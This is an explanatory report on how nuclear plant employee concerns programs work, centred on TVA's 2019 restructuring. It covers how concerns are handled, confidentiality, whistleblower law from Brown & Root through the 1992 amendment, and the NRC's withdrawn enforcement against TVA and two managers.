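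The evidence on how the change affected workers is mixed, and most of it is early. NRC staff said their interviews showed no discernible effect on employees' willingness to raise nuclear safety concerns or use the ECP. But at Sequoyah in June 2019, 31% of the people inspectors asked about the plan worried that the program wouldn't be independent of management, though most would still use it. In its assessment that November, Oak Ridge found that the change had made some employees more hesitant to speak up and that others were confused about the new program. Nobody who mentioned TVA's announcement thought the company had handled it well.

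Lochbaum also cited a rise in allegations to the NRC. At Browns Ferry they jumped in the second quarter of 2019, when TVA announced the change, and the NRC's enforcement office noted that the two coincided. The figures for Watts Bar are weaker evidence. Allegations there were high in the first half of 2019, but half of that period came before the announcement, and the total for the year fell. In April 2020 the enforcement office said it was too early to tell whether the new program would help. This doesn't contradict the inspectors' findings, because they had looked for harm, but the new team had only just started when the inspectors visited Watts Bar and Browns Ferry.

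Some of the evidence against TVA no longer holds. Lochbaum relied partly on a March 2020 NRC letter listing apparent violations by managers who had allegedly punished employees for raising concerns, in some cases through the ECP. That August, the NRC announced a penalty of $606,942 over the treatment of two former employees (NRC, 2020). TVA challenged the case, and in November 2021 a licensing board, which hears such disputes, ruled for the company on three of the four violations and part of the fourth. The NRC then withdrew all four violations and the penalty (*Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order*).

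The petition seems to have ended without any action against TVA. The last item in the NRC's docket, *2.206 Petition Regarding Tennessee Valley Authority Changes to Employee Concerns Program Structure* (2020), is dated 6 August 2020. The docket lists no order to TVA and no director's decision, the formal ruling that follows when the NRC accepts a petition. This suggests that the board did not change the view it took in April.

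### The managers' complaint and the program since

Babb, Fults and Richerson filed a separate retaliation complaint with the US Department of Labor in November 2019. They alleged that TVA had forced them into less valuable jobs, that managers had interfered with ECP investigations, and that the company had begun treating their contacts with the NRC with suspicion. They said TVA had told them to go through the licensing department to contact the NRC's resident inspector. Richerson and Babb had moved to quality assurance. Fults had a six-month placement outside the nuclear business and, according to the complaint, had applied for 13 permanent jobs without getting an offer.

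They asked for their old jobs back, compensation, an apology in the company newsletter, and a public statement that TVA hadn't removed them for poor performance. TVA said it had changed the jobs and hadn't punished the people in them. Williams later said that the former staff had received equivalent or better permanent posts. All three were still at TVA in other roles when they spoke to the NRC seven months later. The Department of Labor doesn't appear to have published an outcome.

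The most recent detailed picture of TVA's program also comes from that June 2020 meeting. The people who introduced themselves included a senior manager for employee concerns, a program manager at Watts Bar, and one representative each at Browns Ferry and Sequoyah. The structure was much like the old one, with someone at each plant and a manager above them, but TVA had changed how it chose these people and what it expected them to do.

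### How far outside management a program can go

More independence would not have solved all of the old program's problems. Fults admitted that the program's effectiveness had depended entirely on "management's receptivity to our feedback". She also said that managers had refused to do some of the work that TVA later relied on to repair the environment at Watts Bar, or hadn't let the ECP do it fully. Workers notice when a program can't get results. In comments for a July 2019 assessment of Watts Bar and TVA's headquarters, employees said they hesitated to raise concerns because they couldn't see what happened afterwards, not because they feared retaliation.

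A program wholly outside management could make this worse. Its staff could conclude that the valve test was wrong, but they couldn't rewrite the procedure, assign a crew or delay a restart. If the company gave them those powers, they would become managers, and workers would need somewhere else to take complaints about them.

It seems better for line management to fix the problem and for the program to decide whether the fix answers the concern. For that to work, managers have to reply to the program in writing by a deadline, and the program needs access to an executive who can overrule them. TVA's new representatives had part of this, since according to Williams they could keep taking a problem to higher levels. But a representative who owes the job partly to the site vice-president has a reason not to take a problem that high.

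The right amount of distance from management also depends on the concern. If a test is badly written, a former craft supervisor who knows the crew may get it corrected the same day, and an outside investigator would mostly add delay. If the technician says that a senior manager ordered people to ignore the test, the investigator's independence matters more than speed. A single program can handle both if the company decides in advance which kinds of concern must go to someone outside the site and lets the program's staff apply that rule.

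## Handling a concern from first contact to closure

TVA put its rules for handling a concern in writing when it opened its permanent ECP in 1986. White (1986), who ran TVA's nuclear business, sent managers the first version in *New TVA Employee Concern Program*. By the end of May, the instructions for site representatives, the staff who took concerns at each plant, ran to 31 pages. These instructions are old, and other companies do some things differently, but they cover most of the decisions involved in handling a concern, from the first telephone call to the closed file.

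### First contact

A TVA worker could raise a concern by visiting the representative's office, telephoning, writing, or stopping the representative in the plant. Supervisors could also refer a concern they couldn't settle. TVA posted a form wherever it posted the NRC's notice to workers. The form had spaces for the equipment affected, the date, any rule broken, the names of others who might know something, and the likely effect if nobody corrected the problem.

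The form was inconsistent about when to use the program. It listed contacting the representative directly as one of several options, but its numbered instructions listed the representative only as a step to take "should the above efforts fail", after the worker had tried a supervisor. A technician who read only the instructions could reasonably conclude that they had to go to a supervisor first.

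Some companies now also offer a hotline run by an outside firm. Duke Energy, in its *Nuclear Employee Concerns Program*, uses EthicsPoint to take reports online and by telephone.

TVA also interviewed people who were leaving. Its disclosure statement had one box for people with no concerns, one for people willing to discuss a concern, and one for people who had a concern but declined to discuss it with TVA, with space to explain why. The last box was a good idea because it could alert TVA to a problem that somebody didn't trust it to handle. But the statement also required a full name, Social Security number and signature, so nervous workers had good reason to tick the box for no concerns.

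The NRC's 2005 guidance recommends exit interviews because people may mention things they weren't comfortable raising while they worked at the site. The interviews are especially useful with contractors, who may leave after a few weeks. The Siemens fuel plant asked departing contractors about concerns and offered them a form. A departing worker has less to lose by speaking up, though a welder who hopes to return for the next refuelling still has something to lose. Witnesses are harder for the investigator to reach once they leave, so the program needs a way to contact people at home, both to ask questions and to tell them how the case ended.

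### The interview

TVA wrote a handbook in about 2010 for supervisors outside its nuclear plants, which an NRC official, Shuttleworth (2019), in *TVA ECP booklet*, later sent to colleagues. Its advice on interviewing would work equally well in an ECP. The supervisor first finds out whether anything could cause death or serious injury, and acts at once if so. Then come the following questions:

- What exactly is the concern, and what will happen if nobody deals with it?
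- Who or what caused it?
- How should it be resolved, and who should be responsible?
- Is the employee afraid of the consequences of speaking out?
- Does the employee want to remain confidential or anonymous?

The supervisor should repeat the concern back to the employee and ask how they would resolve it. Asking doesn't commit the company to the employee's solution, but it gives program staff an early idea of what answer the employee would accept.

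Under the 1986 rules, the employee read the interview record and signed it to confirm it was accurate. This is an easy way to stop an investigator from answering the wrong question, the problem Frank Bausmer described at Sequoyah.

### What a promise of confidentiality covers

A technician at TVA who wanted confidentiality signed an agreement with the program. TVA promised not to identify the technician to anyone outside the company, except public agencies such as the NRC that needed the information for their work. Inside TVA, the program could give the name only to staff of the general counsel or the inspector general who needed it, which excluded line managers.

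The promise had limits. A court or hearing board could order TVA to disclose the name. TVA would then tell the court about the agreement and, if that didn't work, try to warn the technician first. White's rules also let TVA treat the technician as having given up confidentiality by:

- doing something likely to reveal the technician's identity
- deliberately giving false information
- giving anybody else information that contradicted the report, before or after making it
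- reporting something connected with the technician's own misconduct.

The conditions about contradictions and misconduct are harder to defend than withdrawing protection from somebody who lies on purpose. A technician who told a supervisor that the valve test went fine, and then told the program the truth, would have contradicted their own report. Somebody who knowingly signed off a bad test might lose protection by admitting it. These may be the people who know most about what happened. The NRC's guidance handles workers' own errors better by suggesting that managers treat self-reporting and prompt correction as mitigating factors.

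Other companies shared the employee's name with different people. According to the NRC's 1993 questionnaires, Siemens could reveal it to anyone with a need to know, while at Shoreham only quality assurance staff knew it. A list of specific offices, like TVA's, is easier to check than a general "need to know", which depends on the judgement of whoever applies it.

Sometimes an investigator can't look into a concern without revealing who raised it. To find out why a manager moved one technician to the night shift, for example, the investigator has to ask about that technician. The program should explain this to the technician and get their agreement before it asks the manager anything.

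### How a technical detail can identify its author

The more specific a complaint is, the more easily colleagues can guess who made it. Suppose forty people at a plant have read the valve test procedure, but only three technicians run the test. A complaint about the procedure's wording could have come from any of the forty, but one about how the valve moves during the test probably came from one of the three. If the complaint mentions that the valve hesitated on the night of 12 February, it points to whoever was on shift. The program could then reveal who complained just by requesting that night's log.

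TVA's confidentiality agreement offered little protection against this. Staff promised to avoid actions that would "clearly be expected" to reveal the technician's identity to the people they spoke to, but only as far as the investigation allowed. The handbook Shuttleworth circulated was more direct, warning supervisors that others might work out who had raised a concern and advising them, depending on the circumstances, to tell the employee so in advance.

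An investigator can make it harder to guess who complained by requesting a year of test records instead of one night's, reviewing several similar valves, and asking all three technicians the same questions, including the one who raised the concern. This takes longer and involves more people. It also won't help much in an emergency, because the shift manager has to know which valve to check.

Records need similar care. At TVA, only the interview record connected a name with a concern. Staff left names out of the computer database and the investigation reports, including the names of people under investigation. They kept the files in locked, fire-rated cabinets and stored an index elsewhere. They also put a yellow sticker on the file of anyone who had asked for confidentiality, although this would have identified those files to an intruder as well as to staff.

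### What anonymity costs

When a report is anonymous, the program has no name to leak or to disclose under a court order. But people can still deduce who wrote it from what it says. The detail about 12 February identifies the technician just as well in an unsigned letter.

Anonymity also makes the investigation harder. If a letter doesn't say which valve it means, the investigator can't ask the author. Nor can the investigator check that the report makes sense, find out whether a supervisor already knew, or watch for retaliation against the author. TVA investigated anonymous concerns in 1986 but warned people that the result would depend on how much detail they gave and that they would get no feedback.

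Some companies have found ways to reply to people who report concerns anonymously. Shoreham posted its answers on site. Duke gives each hotline user a report number and has them choose a PIN. After three to five business days, they can use these to read any reply or question and add information. This lets the company and an anonymous person correspond, but only if the person checks back. The NRC considers a feedback process most effective when it is flexible enough to include people who want anonymity.

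For a technical problem like the valve test, a confidential report is usually better than an anonymous one because the investigator will have questions for the worker. An anonymous report may be better if the worker doesn't trust the program's staff or wouldn't report the problem otherwise.

### Checking for immediate danger

Some concerns can't wait for an investigation. Under White's rules, a TVA representative who thought that work might have to stop had to contact the site director or senior shift manager within 24 hours. The representative had to consider whether the public or employees faced an immediate threat, whether work could continue without affecting the plant's quality, and whether somebody had deliberately broken the law. The representative could recommend stopping work, but the decision belonged to the site director or another responsible manager, who knew what else was happening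 in the plant.

A separate rule covered defects that TVA might have to report to the NRC. The representative had to tell a senior manager within 48 hours and follow up in writing. The representative needed some evidence that the defect existed, such as findings from an equipment inspection or a document review, but didn't have to wait for the full investigation, which could take weeks. For the valve, reading the test procedure might be enough.

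### Ranking the concern

The representative put each concern into one of nine subject categories, such as welding, operations or industrial safety, and one of four safety classes:

- nuclear safety related
- safety significant
- industrial safety related, for other dangers to employees or the public
- not safety related.

TVA defined "nuclear safety related" broadly, to include any concern that cast doubt on whether critical equipment could do its job. The relevant activities ranged from design and purchasing to inspection and testing. The valve test would clearly qualify. The representative had to justify in writing any classification except "not safety related". That seems backwards, because wrongly choosing "not safety related" is the error most likely to leave a dangerous problem waiting.

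The representative decided which cases to investigate first by considering how serious the effects would be if the concern were true. TVA's factors included cost, delay and possible violations of NRC rules. The NRC's later guidance makes safety a primary factor in setting priorities and in deciding how deep the evaluation should go.

The representative also had to ask whether the same problem could exist elsewhere. To find out, they assumed the concern was true and looked for a reasonable link with other equipment or plants, such as a shared test procedure. If they found one, they notified the other sites and recorded the date and time. Each representative sent the program manager a report by noon every Monday, and the manager shared the reports so all the sites could look for common problems.

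The representative handled harassment and intimidation concerns differently, by telling the program manager, making only a preliminary assessment and sending a summary of about half a page, without starting an investigation.

### Gathering evidence and reaching a finding

The representative could investigate a technical concern alone or assemble a team with the right expertise and no involvement in the matter. Before starting, they could search the database for similar cases. If somebody at the same site had already raised an identical concern, TVA allowed the representative to rely on the earlier investigation and repair. This saves work, but a second complaint may mean that the first repair failed. Shoreham's staff therefore looked for repeat concerns to check whether their program was working.

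Reviewing documents before interviewing people can help protect confidentiality. If the investigator starts with the procedure, its revision history and the test results, many of the basic facts may be clear before anyone in the work group learns that there is a case. The investigator can then use interviews to find out what the documents don't show, such as whether the supervisor knew about the problem.

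An investigator can also address the literal complaint but miss the conditions that led to it. At Peach Bottom, NRC inspectors found that workers generally felt free to raise concerns. But they told Exelon, the plant's operator, that some ECP investigations needed to explore more rigorously the underlying conditions and the possible effect on how workers saw their workplace. In the valve case, the investigator should find out whether the test is adequate and also why nobody corrected it after the technician spoke up.

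Giving each part of a concern its own finding helps because the evidence may support a complaint about a test but not the claim that a supervisor deliberately ignored it. "Not substantiated" should mean only that the investigator didn't find enough evidence, since an honest worker may be right about something that left no record. Companies don't seem to have used "substantiated" consistently. In the 1993 questionnaires, Shoreham described every concern as substantiated, while Siemens put the figure at 20%.

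### Correcting the problem and closing the file

The program gives its findings to the department responsible, which must correct the problem. For a serious safety issue, the NRC recommends finding the root cause and checking how far the problem extends. For example, rewriting one test would not be enough if eleven others contained the same mistake.

The handbook for TVA's non-nuclear supervisors set a target of checking a concern, resolving it and following up within 30 days of first contact. This is reasonable for many workplace problems, but a repair at a nuclear plant may have to wait until the reactor shuts down for refuelling. A program under pressure to meet the target might close a case when a manager promises to act. It would be safer to record the date of the finding separately and close the case only after somebody outside the responsible department has checked the work. At Shoreham,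 for example, the line organisation followed up on concerns and quality assurance staff checked the closure.

TVA's inspector general has examined how well staff kept to the procedure. For its 2006 review, TVA OIG read all 248 files that the programs had provided as closed between June 2004 and the start of May 2006. TVA's own staff had handled 126 of the cases, and its contractors' programs the other 122. The reviewers concluded that staff had generally addressed the issues, but they found several problems with the records:

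- In four cases at Browns Ferry, staff had granted confidentiality but the reviewers couldn't find a signed agreement. The workers had telephoned and never came in to sign one.
- Several files had no closure sheet, which should have given the date and reason for closing the case.
- The files kept by one contractor, Stone & Webster, were less detailed at Watts Bar and Sequoyah than at Browns Ferry.

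The four missing agreements matter because the agreement also told workers about court orders and the ways they could lose protection. Without it, those four callers may have thought they had a stronger promise than they did. The program could have read the terms over the telephone, recorded the caller's consent and sent a copy to the caller's home. The report doesn't give the number of confidential cases, so it's impossible to tell how often this happened. A missing closure sheet makes it harder to tell later whether the company fixed the fault or stopped looking.

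The overall result is encouraging, but a file that shows somebody answered a concern may not contain enough to show that the answer was right. The reviewers also left out open cases, which would include any concerns that staff had neglected for years.

### Telling people what happened

Before it issued the 2005 guidance, the NRC outlined good practice in *SCWE Best Practices* (SCWE stands for safety conscious work environment). The document suggests speaking to the worker when the concern arrives, to check that the program has understood it; after the evaluation, to explain the proposed action; and when the case closes. Privacy may limit what the program can say, especially if the company has disciplined somebody.

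Nearly all the programs in the NRC's 1993 survey took anonymous reports and gave feedback to people who raised concerns. But only 37% distributed the resolutions of anonymous concerns, and only 30% publicised the resolutions of valid concerns. At most sites, then, someone who reported a concern anonymously might never get an answer, and other workers might never learn that the program had fixed anything.

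Keeping results quiet hurts a program even when its investigations are good. If the company corrects the valve test without explaining why, the crew sees only a revised procedure and has no reason to connect it with the ECP. An employee who is unhappy with the program may tell the whole crew, so over time workers hear mostly about its failures. Those who share the technician's doubt may report the same problem again or take it to the NRC, a pattern the agency had noticed by 1984. Others may hesitate to speak up at all, as some TVA employees did in 2019.

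Programs have good reasons to be careful about what they publicize. On a small site, a notice about one valve may identify the person who complained. Siemens shared its answers to anonymous concerns, especially concerns about safety, but not its answers to concerns about personnel matters. A program can usually describe the fault and the repair without saying when the concern arrived or which crew it came from. If the concern was raised confidentially, the person who raised it can check the wording before the notice goes out.

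According to the supervisors' handbook, the most important action is telling the employee what the company has done. Even an employee who disagrees with the outcome can then see that somebody took the concern seriously.

### Appeals and the right to go to the NRC

A worker who thinks the answer is wrong needs a way to appeal it. The NRC recommends a process such as mediation or a formal procedure for differing professional opinions. At Shoreham, a dissatisfied worker could have the hotline reissue the concern. This was simple and preserved anonymity, but the same small staff might give the same answer. At Siemens, the general manager made the final decision, or the president did if the worker had exhausted every other route.

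TVA's written policy went further. *Communications Practice 5*, dated March 2005, required executives to inform the board of directors about views they hadn't resolved to the employee's satisfaction, and the board would review and act on them. TVA replaced it with *Expressing Concerns and Differing Views* (2010). An appeal to the board gets past a plant manager who won't listen, but it's a slow way to settle a concern about one valve. An appeal to an executive outside the plant would be quicker. In either case, the program should present the appeal for a worker who wants to stay confidential.

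Workers don't have to finish the company's process before they contact the NRC. TVA's policy said they were free to go to the agency directly and listed the NRC's telephone numbers. The best times to remind workers of this are at the first interview, before they commit to the internal process, and again when the program gives its answer. A reminder given only after an unsuccessful appeal could make the NRC look like the last stage of the company's procedure.

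### An invented case

The following invented case is set at a nuclear plant in 2026 and combines TVA's 1986 time limits with the later advice on feedback and appeals. A technician thinks a valve test is too easy because the instructions tell the crew to open and close the valve once before timing it. That first movement can free a valve that has started to stick, so the timed movement looks normal. Only three technicians run the test.

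| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 3.40 p.m. | Contact | The technician telephones the ECP. The representative asks about immediate danger and learns that the reactor is running and may need the valve. They agree to meet that evening, away from the plant. |
| 2 March, 5.30 p.m. | Confidentiality | The representative explains the limits of confidentiality, warns that colleagues may guess who complained, and gives the technician the NRC's number. The technician chooses a confidential report and signs the agreement. |
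| 2 March, 5.45 p.m. | Interview | The technician describes the test and says that a supervisor's response was to leave it alone. They record two questions: does the test hide a sticking valve, and did the supervisor ignore a warning? The technician signs the record. |
| 2 March, 7.15 p.m. | Safety check | The representative reads the procedure, which supports the technician's account, and calls the shift manager. With the technician's consent, the representative identifies the valve but not the person. |
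| 3 March | Safety check | A crew tests the valve without moving it first. It closes in 8 seconds, against a limit of 10 and a usual result of 6. The shift manager decides that it can still do its job. The licensing department finds nothing that the company must report to the NRC. |
| 4 March | Ranking | The representative classifies the concern as nuclear safety related and gives it priority. Eleven other valve tests include the same step, so the representative also alerts the company's other plant. |
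| 5 March | Choice of investigator | The representative rules out the engineer who wrote the test and chooses one from the other plant. |
| 6–13 March | Evidence | The investigator reviews two years of results for all twelve valves, then interviews all three technicians, their supervisors and the test engineers. |
| 17 March | Finding | The investigator substantiates the complaint about the test. The supervisor had heard the technician's doubt but believed that engineers had approved the extra step. The investigator finds no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. |
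| 20 March | Corrective action | The engineering manager agrees in writing to correct all twelve tests by 3 April and repeat them by 17 April. |
| 24 March | Feedback | The technician accepts both findings but objects that nobody has explained why the valve has slowed down. |
| 31 March | Appeal | The representative takes the objection to an executive outside the plant, who orders an inspection. Mechanics find hardened grease and replace it. |
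| 17 April | Checking the work | The representative reads the new procedures and test results. All twelve valves pass. |
| 20 April | Closure | The representative completes the closure sheet, agrees the wording of a site notice with the technician, and repeats that the technician can still go to the NRC. |

The case takes 49 days, over the handbook's 30-day target, but the shift manager knows the valve's condition within a day. The quick retest could reveal the technician's identity, because the other two technicians may wonder why a crew retested that valve on 3 March. The representative accepts the risk because a sticking valve can't wait. The wider review of twelve valves makes the source a little less obvious afterwards.

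If the technician had sent an unsigned letter instead, the company could still have corrected all twelve tests. But the investigator probably wouldn't have known which supervisor to ask about the earlier warning. Unless the technician had followed the case through a hotline or notice board, nobody would have appealed, and the hardened grease might have stayed in the valve.

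## Protecting people who use the program

A technician who reports a doubtful valve test to an employee concerns program has told the company, but not the government. Until October 1992, a nuclear company in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, where the Fifth Circuit court of appeals hears federal cases, could fire someone for a purely internal safety report without breaking the federal law on nuclear whistleblowers. The same law protected employees who went to the NRC, so reporting only to the company could be riskier.

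### The Brown & Root ruling

In 1978, Congress amended the Energy Reorganization Act to bar employers from punishing anyone who started a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, testified in one, or took part in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. Congress didn't specify whether raising a concern with a supervisor counted as an "action".

The Fifth Circuit answered this question in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). Charles Atchison inspected welds for Brown & Root, the main contractor building the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. In March and April 1982 he raised three sets of problems. The first concerned welds outside his assignment, and his superior told him that a more senior manager thought he was going beyond his job. A later inspection confirmed some of the defects. The third concerned the qualifications of inspectors who worked for the plant's owner. That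 April the senior manager wrote that Atchison "refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and the company fired him.

The Department of Labor judge who heard Atchison's case found that he had lied on his job application, and she believed nothing he said without corroboration. She still found that Brown & Root had fired him for his reports and that its stated reasons were pretexts. The Secretary of Labor agreed but refused to give him his job back.

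The court threw out that decision in December 1984. It reasoned that "action", coming after a list of formal proceedings, probably meant something similar to a proceeding. Only a year before it passed the nuclear law, Congress had expressly protected miners who complained to their employers, so it knew how to write such a rule. The judges also worried that if an inspector's internal reports were protected, a company might be unable to discipline any engineer who disagreed with it about a design.

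The argument from the wording was reasonable, but the result undercut the NRC, which ten months earlier had urged companies to set up internal channels so that fewer concerns would reach the agency. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had already ruled the other way. According to the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the Secretary objected in 1987 that the law protected people "about to" go to the NRC. A worker who threatened to call the agency was therefore better protected than one who quietly told the boss. In another case that year, the Secretary pointed out that people who have the courtesy to go to their employer first need protection just as much.

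### Ronald Goldstein and SAFETEAM

Ronald Goldstein worked for Ebasco Constructors at the South Texas nuclear site, which Houston Lighting & Power was building. He took concerns to the utility's quality assurance staff and to its concerns program, called SAFETEAM like Detroit Edison's. According to the NRC's *Fact Sheet for Discrimination Cases* (1994), he reported a damaged piece of equipment and a pipe altered without the correct inspection procedure. He also complained about missing paperwork and a lack of desk space for his records.

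Goldstein's reports seem to have protected him at first. In September 1985, someone whose name the NRC blacked out took him off a list of candidates for a December layoff, knowing that quality assurance staff were looking into his concerns. Ebasco laid him off in April 1986, after poor performance evaluations.

The Labor Department's first investigators found no discrimination, but a judge disagreed in March 1988. Ebasco had used largely subjective evaluations to choose whom to lay off, and the supervisor who evaluated Goldstein had already clashed with him. The judge accepted that Goldstein was disruptive, but found that his quality complaints had also motivated the company to lay him off. Ebasco hadn't proved that it would have done so if he hadn't made them.

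Later that month the NRC asked the utility about the possible effect on other workers. The utility replied that there was no chilling effect and enclosed the results of investigations by Ebasco and by SAFETEAM, the program Goldstein had turned to for help.

The Secretary of Labor took until April 1992 to uphold the judge's decision. Ebasco appealed, and on 19 February 1993 the Fifth Circuit vacated the order because internal reports weren't protected. The NRC wrote to the Department of Labor in March, asking that the court stop applying its Brown & Root rule. In May the NRC accepted the decision and closed its own file without penalising anyone. The Secretary dismissed the case that August, more than seven years after the layoff.

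### The 1992 amendment

By then Congress had changed the law. The amendment, which President Bush signed on 24 October 1992, applied only to claims filed from that day on, so it did not help Goldstein. Six years later, the Fifth Circuit (1999) still applied the old law to a former Brown & Root worker who had waited more than a decade for a hearing.

The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) sets out the changes. The law now expressly protects an employee who "notified his employer of an alleged violation" of the nuclear safety laws. It also protects an employee who refuses to do something those laws forbid, if the employee has told the employer what is illegal about it. Workers now have 180 days to file a complaint instead of 30. If a judge recommends a ruling in the worker's favour, the Secretary must order reinstatement and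 back pay without waiting for the final decision. A sponsor of that change cited a Detroit Edison worker who had waited almost five years between the recommended ruling and the final decision.

The law doesn't protect an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer. A technician who knowingly signed off on a bad valve test might lose protection, but not if a supervisor had told them to sign it. In 2005 the Fifth Circuit conceded that Congress had shown its decision in Brown & Root to be wrong on internal complaints.

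### What a worker has to show today

A worker who wants a personal remedy complains to the Department of Labor, as TVA's displaced ECP managers did in 2019. The worker has to show that each of the following is more likely than not:

1. The worker did something the law protects, such as reporting a safety concern.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. The employer took an action that affected the worker's pay or other terms of employment.
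4. The protected activity was a contributing factor in that action.

The company can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Before 1992, employers had to show only that this was more likely than not. The worker's case also became easier to prove, because a "contributing factor" can be less important than the "motivating factor" that the old test required.

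A company's reason for punishing an employee is often hard to separate from the employee's safety complaint. The Employment Law Group's *Whistleblower Law Blog* describes the case of Speegle, a supervisor who objected to apprentices applying paint coatings in a nuclear plant. Stone & Webster fired him, ostensibly for insubordination after an obscene outburst at a meeting. Under the standard from his case, the judge asks whether the company would still have punished the employee without the protected activity and the facts entangled with it.

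To be protected, a worker doesn't have to cite a regulation or prove that anyone broke one, and a spoken question to a foreman can be enough. But courts have required the concern to involve safety "definitively and specifically". In 2014, a federal court decided that a worker at Energy Northwest wasn't protected when he argued about which department should fix a violation and how serious to call it. A doubt about whether a valve will close would clearly qualify, while a complaint about overtime usually wouldn't. An ECP that accepts both should explain the difference, because people may assume that using the program protects them whatever they report.

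If the program keeps a technician's name secret, a hostile manager has less chance to retaliate. But if the manager guesses the name and retaliates, the technician has to prove that the manager knew who had used the program.

The GAO's *Nuclear Employee Safety Concerns* (1997) explains that the Department of Labor can order reinstatement, back pay, damages and legal costs. The NRC can punish the company but can't get the worker these remedies. The law gave Labor 90 days to finish a case, but in 1993 its inspector general found that the 26 oldest cases awaiting a final decision had been at that stage for an average of 7.5 years. The NRC's 1994 review concluded that workers were, in many respects, responsible for their own protection, and that the prospect of long and expensive litigation could discourage them from speaking up. Labor had cleared the backlog by 1997.

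### Reviewing a punishment before it takes effect

A company can prevent some of these cases by having somebody independent check a proposed dismissal or suspension. Millstone did this during its recovery, and TVA uses an Executive Review Board. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021), TVA's board typically includes a senior vice-president, the head of its safety culture panel, and representatives of the personnel department, the company's lawyers and the ECP. The board checks whether the punishment is consistent with company practice and whether protected activity played any part in it.

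A board that reviews proposed punishments relies heavily on what the manager proposing the punishment tells it. The ECP representative may know, for instance, that the worker made a confidential report last month, but can't tell the other members without breaking the program's promise of confidentiality. The representative can ask the worker privately for permission to raise it. If the worker refuses, the representative can still question whether the evidence justifies the punishment.

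In its 1996 policy statement, the NRC expects senior managers to be told when somebody alleges retaliation and to make sure that managers at the right level review the disputed decision. Industry commenters had understood the draft to mean that senior managers should resolve each case personally, which they called too prescriptive. The NRC prefers an early internal solution because it disrupts the workplace less than one imposed from outside. If the company decides that the punishment was justified, the agency suggests telling colleagues, as far as privacy allows, that managers reviewed it and still want to hear concerns.

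The NRC's 1994 review team thought this should start even earlier. If the agency received a credible report that someone reasonably feared retaliation, and that person agreed to be identified, the team wanted the agency to contact senior managers before any retaliation occurred.

### The holding period

In 1997, the NRC considered requiring a holding period, which keeps or restores a worker's pay and benefits while a retaliation complaint is examined. The company doesn't have to admit wrongdoing. The worker can afford to pursue the complaint, and colleagues don't see someone lose their income soon after raising a concern.

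The 1994 team recommended that power reactor operators and large fuel plants voluntarily adopt holding periods, lasting at least until the company resolved the matter or the Department of Labor finished its investigation. If the NRC later found discrimination, the team wanted it to reduce the penalty for a company that had used a holding period. Industry commenters objected that employers should decide whether to use holding periods and that the NRC shouldn't consider that decision when judging whether a company had acted reasonably. In its 1996 statement, the NRC made holding periods entirely voluntary for both sides and said it didn't expect companies to adopt them.

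One practical objection, which the NRC cited in 1998, is that a worker who expects a legitimate layoff could allege retaliation to stay on the payroll. A company may also have to pay someone it had good reason to fire, since raising a concern doesn't make anyone immune from discipline. If the period lasts through every appeal, it could cost years of salary.

Ending the protection when the Department of Labor finishes its first investigation would limit what the licensee spends and the reward for a false claim. It wouldn't stop a worker on full pay from losing their place at work. If a technician goes home on full pay while their supervisor stays, the crew may reasonably think the technician is being punished. Where possible, it would be better to keep the worker in the same job under a different supervisor.

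### When the company investigates itself

A company that investigates a retaliation claim is investigating whether it broke the law. If its investigator finds retaliation, the report may help the worker win damages and help the NRC fine the company. This conflict of interest is greatest when the company's own lawyers investigate.

TVA had this problem in its corporate licensing department. Between July 2016 and September 2017, its ECP received three complaints about the department's director, Erin Henderson. According to the NRC's *Summary of Office of Investigations (OI) Report No. 2-2019-015* (2021), the program concluded that her behaviour could discourage people from raising safety concerns, but didn't find that she had intended to retaliate. In March 2018, Henderson filed her own complaint, alleging that several employees were harassing and undermining her. They included Beth Wetzel,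 who worked for her, and Michael McBrearty, who worked in licensing at the Sequoyah plant. Everyone she named had previously complained to her, her superior, the ECP or the NRC.

TVA assigned a company lawyer to investigate. The employees he interviewed thought he was looking into how Henderson treated them, and Wetzel told him that Henderson was "vindictive". An NRC reviewer later asked in a margin note whether the lawyer had misled the employees, but the summary doesn't include an answer. Wetzel also emailed Henderson's superior, Joseph Shea, accusing Henderson of using company procedures to retaliate against people. Shea passed this to the lawyers.

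The lawyer concluded that McBrearty had harassed Henderson. TVA put McBrearty on paid leave for 83 days, until he resigned to take another job. The lawyer's final report described Wetzel's repeated accusations as disrespectful but didn't recommend firing her. According to the NRC's summary, Shea asked the lawyers for a recommendation specifically about Wetzel, and they then recommended dismissal. The Executive Review Board agreed that dismissing her wasn't retaliation. TVA fired Wetzel in January 2019, partly for what she had said in the lawyer's interview.

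Labor's investigators found merit in Wetzel's complaint and treated the interview itself as protected activity. In August 2020 the NRC went further, treating Henderson's complaint and the lawyers' investigation as retaliation in themselves. It acted against TVA and both managers, but none of the actions lasted:

| Target | What the NRC did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Shea | Banned him from NRC-licensed work for five years, effective immediately | The commissioners upheld a ruling against the ban's immediate effect, and NRC staff withdrew the whole order on 22 January 2021 |
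| Erin Henderson | Issued a notice of violation alleging deliberate misconduct | NRC staff withdrew it the same day |
| TVA | Alleged four violations and imposed a $606,942 penalty | NRC staff withdrew everything on 8 November 2021, five days after losing most of the case |

In Shea's case, a licensing board found no evidence that the lawyers and the review board had served as "cover" for deliberate misconduct. Their advice supported his claim that he believed he was acting properly. Wilson cited the commissioners' ruling on Shea in *Rescission of August 24, 2020, Notice of Violation*, when he withdrew the case against Henderson.

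The NRC staff continued the case against TVA, arguing that the company's investigation was meant to confirm conclusions TVA had already reached. They also argued that an action is retaliation if it would deter a reasonable worker from speaking up. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board replied that some other laws use that test, but this one covers only changes to pay or other terms of employment. A colleague's complaint doesn't change those terms, and neither does an investigation or a period of paid leave by itself. The board also asked how an employer could know whether a complaint was retaliatory before investigating it.

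The employer newsletter Nuclear Employer Alert had made a similar objection in 2020 in *NRC Cites TVA, Two Senior Leaders for Discrimination Violations*. It argued that when two employees accuse each other, the NRC was in effect telling the company to decide which of them was retaliating before investigating either claim. That is a good reason not to treat every investigation as retaliation, but the NRC staff were right that an investigation can frighten people. Under the board's reading, a manager could respond to a safety concern by starting an investigation of the person who raised it, and the law would offer no remedy until the company changed that person's job or pay.

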